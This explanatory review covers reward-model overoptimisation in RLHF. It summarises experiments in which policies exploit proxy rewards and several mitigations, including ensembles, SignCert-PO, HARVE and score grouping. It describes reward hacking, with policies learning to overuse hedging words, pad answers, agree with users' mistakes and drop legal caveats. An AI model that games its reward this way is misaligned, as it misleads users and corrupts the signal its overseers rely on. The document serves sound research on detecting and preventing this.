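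| Samples (N) | Chance of at least one flawed response | Average winning score | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.0 | −1.1 |

Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 1,000 nearly doubles the score, but the selected responses become worse on average than a response picked at random. A benchmark of random pairs would hardly detect the flaw, because only about one pair in 500 contains such a response.

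### The gold-model experiment

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this effect with a reward model in place of the people whose preferences a reward model normally learns. They used the 6B reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" judge and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs to serve as proxies for the gold judge. Finally, they optimised a 1.2B policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold judge.

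The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Let K be the KL divergence from the starting policy, and d its square root. The gain in gold score closely followed these curves:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The constant α describes the early gain and β the later loss, and both differ between the two methods. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α / (2β), with a gain of α² / (4β). For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when K is 6.25, or about 1,400 samples. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

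Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000, which is good evidence that it is more than a convenient fit. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies and more preference data both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but making four passes through the same data did not. A 6B policy gained less than the 1.2B policy because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

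Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, so knowing a safe value of K for one method helps little in choosing one for the other. In these runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence.

### Newer experiments with Llama-3 models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold judge to study how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6B to 4B parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used each for best-of-N with up to 8,192 samples. In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that the gain in gold score can't exceed

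σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the spread of gold scores, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The policy can't concentrate on the best responses if K is too small, or if M is too small for the reward model to identify them. Raising K far beyond log(pM) therefore adds risk but no potential gain.

The formula implies that more data helps only slowly. As the number of comparisons, M, rises from 600 to 300,000, √(log M) grows by 40%. In the experiments, the highest gold score was close to linear in √(log M), with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of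 prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) used Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 as the gold judge for their smaller policies. On a summarisation task, the gold score peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then collapsed, while the proxy's score kept rising. The proxy's accuracy on the policy's current responses fell towards 50%, the level of chance, as the policy moved away from its starting point.

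In both experiments, the Llama-based model was the judge, and the models being optimised came from other families. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested a proxy reward model that they trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two kinds of preference pair. In 80% of the pairs, one response followed the instructions and the other did not. In the remaining 20%, the responses were equally correct, but the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe".

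A policy trained on the resulting scores first got better at following instructions and then got worse. A program can check whether a response follows the instructions, so measuring this decline does not require a simulated judge. The policy also used more hedging words as training went on. When asked a riddle whose answer was a casino, it eventually put "possibly" into almost every part of its reply.

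### What a simulated judge cannot show about people

Unlike a gold reward model, people disagree with one another, get tired and change their minds, so they may see quality fall at a different point. A gold reward model may also share the proxy's biases. The Skywork judge in the summarisation experiment often scores a detailed wrong answer higher than a short correct one. If a policy learned to pad its answers, such a judge could give them higher scores even though a careful reader would think they had got worse.

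Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used human ratings instead. They took existing datasets in which several people had rated the same summaries, translations or stories, and calculated how the average rating changes as a proxy's scores give some items more weight. For a small divergence K, the gain is approximately

A · √K + B · K, with A = √2 · Cov(rating, score) / SD(score)

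This has the same shape as Gao and colleagues' best-of-N curve. A depends on how well the scores track the ratings on average. B measures how the gain curves as weight shifts to the highest scores, and a negative B means the gain begins to level off. Two proxies can have the same correlation with human ratings but different values of B, so correlation alone isn't enough to predict the result of optimisation.

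Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gains on the rest more accurately than with A alone. But they tested the formula only up to K = 0.1, and even choosing the better of two responses gives K = 0.19. Their optimisation was therefore much weaker than in the runs where gold scores collapsed, and we can't infer from their experiment where people would start to see a decline.

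### Style can outweigh correctness

Optimisation is most dangerous when a reward model overrates something that a policy can easily add, such as length or formatting. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using URM-LLaMa-3-8B. A correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat that mentions quantum superposition scores 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong but lowers the score only to 4.47. Adding a vague clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raises its score to 4.66.

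RM-Bench tests this systematically on chat, code, maths and safety. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong response, so the reward model can't rely on differences between two chatbots' styles. GPT-4o then rewrote each response in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. In three "easy" comparisons the right response has the more elaborate style, in three "normal" ones the styles match, and in three "hard" ones the wrong response is more elaborate. Liu and colleagues at Skywork report these accuracies:

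| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 83.9 | 73.2 | 56.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 91.3 | 79.9 | 57.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 84.1 | 67.8 |
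| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

Every column compares the same right and wrong answers, written in different styles. The change in style alone lowers the Gemma-based model's accuracy from 88.9% to 42.1%, which is below chance. Using a larger model doesn't reliably prevent this, since both 70B models also do badly on the hard comparisons. Skywork's second generation does much better, and its 8B version loses only about ten points between easy and hard. However, the short versions of the answers are summaries, so they may leave out useful detail, and some readers might reasonably prefer a long answer with one small error.

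### Flattery, missing caveats and equally good answers

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a test for problems other than length and formatting. Its good and bad responses have almost the same length. For its 784 professional questions, on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys drafted or revised good answers. GPT-5-mini then introduced one fault into each, and law students reviewed the pairs. The faults include citing fake or unsupported authorities, agreeing too readily with the user and dropping necessary caveats.

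GRM-Llama-3.2-3B preferred the properly cautious answer in only 21% of the pairs that tested missing caveats, even though its extra text loss was meant to make it more robust. FsfairX, the Llama-3-8B model that ArmoRM extends, chose it in 40%, Skywork's first-generation Llama model in 63%, and the second-generation 3B version in 76%. Each figure comes from only about 70 pairs, but the gap between GRM and the best Llama model is far too large to be due to chance. A policy trained with GRM's scores could learn to sound more certain than the law allows.

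Skywork's second generation also sometimes favours answers that agree with a user's mistake, and it can rank the same answers differently when someone rewords the request. Fein and colleagues, and Zhou and Li, measured these weaknesses.

Reward models also give different scores to equally good answers. Viswanathan and colleagues asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. A first-generation Skywork model gave Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, a score of −1.3. Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, got −19.3, lower than the −18.8 for Jack Sock, who won nothing that year, so the model may be rewarding fame.

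On the Ties questions from RewardBench 2, the same reward model scored right answers above wrong ones 99% of the time. But it gave equally good answers similar scores (within a tenth of the normalised range for that prompt) only 42% of the time. Reinforcement learning treats score differences between equally good answers as differences in quality.

### Ensembles

A natural remedy is to train several reward models and distrust any response on which they disagree. One common version subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average score:

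r = mean(r₁, …, r_n) − λ · variance(r₁, …, r_n)

If three reward models all score a plain answer at 5, its score stays at 5. If they score a strange answer at 9, 8 and 1, the average is 6, but with λ = 0.1 the variance penalty lowers it to 4.7, so the plain answer ranks higher.

Ono and colleagues compared an ensemble of three reward models with ordinary reinforcement learning. The table shows how often Skywork's Llama-based judge preferred the policy's response to a human-written reference.

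| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | One reward model | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |

The ensemble prevented the damage on general instructions but did worse than a single reward model on both summarisation tasks. Its members were smaller than the single model, to keep the total number of parameters comparable. Using larger members for Pythia 1B did not improve the result.

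Earlier studies found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but fail when all the members make the same mistake. This seriously limits ensembles of open reward models, because many of these models share a base model, preference data or both. Three models built on Llama-3.1-8B and trained on Skywork's data would probably share many biases, so a penalty for disagreement between their scores would be small where it is most needed.

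### Checking the sign of the advantage

Ono and colleagues propose a cheaper method that uses a single reward model. If a response's advantage A_j (here its score minus the group average) has the wrong sign, training pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how far the weights of the reward head would have to move to reverse the sign:

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

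Here h_j is the response's last hidden state and h̄ is the group average. SignCert-PO then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where ε sets how cautious the method is. Suppose two responses both score 2 points above average, but one is at distance 10 from the average hidden state and the other at distance 40. Their values of Δ are 0.2 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the first keeps half its advantage, while the second has its advantage multiplied by −1, so training makes it less likely despite its high score.

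With SignCert-PO, the Pythia 1B policy won 60.0% of comparisons, up from 21.0% with ordinary training, and the Qwen2.5 1.5B policy's result on general instructions rose from 26.9% to 48.6%. For Qwen2.5 1.5B on summaries, SignCert-PO made no difference, while a method that changes reward model training reached 78.3%. The correction is drastic, since it reversed the sign for 40% of responses in the Pythia runs.

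SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty, since the gold score collapsed when the penalty was very small. It also can't detect when a reward model is confidently wrong, because a large scoring error can produce a large Δ. The team chose the settings for every method using the gold judge's verdicts, and a developer working with human judges would not have as many verdicts to use.

### Editing the reward head

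HARVE changes the reward model itself, without retraining it. It starts with pairs in which the reward model prefers a response with a known fault, such as a fake citation. For each type of fault, it averages the difference between the hidden states of the faulty and good responses, which gives a direction in the network's internal space. It then subtracts the part of the reward head's weights w that lies along these directions:

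w_new = w − α · P · w

The matrix P projects w onto the space that the directions span. The edit scales the reward for moving along any of these directions by a factor of 1 − α. At α = 1 the reward disappears, and above 1 it becomes a penalty. HARVE uses values of α between 1.10 and 2.50, so every edited model penalises features it used to reward.

| Reward model | Targeted faults, before → after | Other faults, before → after | Hard RM-Bench pairs, before → after |
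|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 46.5 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 84.4 | 53.0 → 56.6 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-8B | 57.5 → 87.0 | 75.7 → 76.6 | 50.5 → 54.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 65.9 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 89.6 | 54.7 → 61.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1 → 92.4 | 85.5 → 86.5 | 69.4 → 70.9 |

Across eight reward models, the edit raised accuracy on the targeted faults by an average of 21.1 points, 13.7 more than the better of two fine-tuning methods. The RM-Bench gains are weaker evidence because the team considered RM-Bench results when choosing α. The averages also include some losses. GRM's accuracy rose from 32% to 64% on hard chat pairs but fell from 36% to 29% on hard maths pairs.

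The edit covers only faults for which someone has already collected examples, and a policy may learn to exploit others during training. Liu, Bo and colleagues did not train a policy with any of the edited models, so it is unknown whether HARVE delays overoptimisation or only shifts it to other faults.

### Rounding the scores into groups

Viswanathan and colleagues handle equally good answers by replacing exact scores with a few levels. To estimate how uncertain a score is, their method scores each response four times with dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the network's activity. It then groups responses whose scores are probably within a set distance of each other, and gives each group a whole number according to its rank.

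For Skywork's models, the distance is 10 points and the required probability is 80%. Suppose two responses score 12 and 5. If each score has a standard deviation of 2, the probability that they are within 10 points of each other is about 86%, so both responses get the same reward. If the standard deviation is 3, the probability is 76%, so they get different rewards.

In the hedging experiment, grouping curbed the overuse of "possibly" and preserved the policy's ability to follow instructions. The team also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four published reward models and tested it on mathematics and instruction following. Grouping clearly improved results in ten of 24 comparisons with the original scores and made no clear difference in the other 14. With GRM and a low KL penalty, for example, the policy scored 45.9 on the MATH test with grouping and 39.5 without it. But it had scored 47.2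 before any training, so grouping mostly limited the damage training did.

The results also varied a lot between runs. With Skywork's second-generation model and a high KL penalty, the average MATH score fell from 51.6 to 33.4 because one of three runs failed badly. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute the failure to a fault that also occurs with ordinary scores.

Grouping can remove small spurious differences but not large ones. Djokovic and Farah, whose scores are 18 points apart, would still end up in different groups, and Farah might share one with Sock. Grouping also discards real differences. On the Ties questions, grouping GRM's scores raised how often it treated equal answers as equal from 41% to 79%, but lowered its success at scoring right answers above wrong ones from 97% to 83%.

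### Updating the reward model with the policy

A fixed reward model becomes less accurate as the policy changes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, which updates the reward model at every training step. R2M feeds the policy's hidden states into the reward model through a small added module and gradually gives them more weight. After each policy update, it pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and trains the added module and the reward head on these preference pairs. A second loss term widens the gaps between scores within a group, whereas grouping narrows them.

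The team used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B to train a policy from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The policy's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 was 22.9 before training, 28.4 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 34.5 with R2M. R2M also produced shorter responses than ordinary training, so added length can't explain the gain. Replacing the policy's hidden states with random noise lowered the score to 25.4, which suggests that the hidden states carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback's test pairs rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

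However, R2M gets no new information about what people want. If the reward model gives the highest score to a padded or flattering response, the update treats that response as the better one and can strengthen the mistake. Anthropic's weekly updates in 2022 avoided this by having crowdworkers compare the new policies' responses, which is slower and more expensive. R2M also moved the policy further from its starting point than ordinary training did, and Huang and colleagues did not track an independent gold score during training. A longer run, with people judging the responses at regular intervals, would show whether R2M prevents a decline or only delays it.
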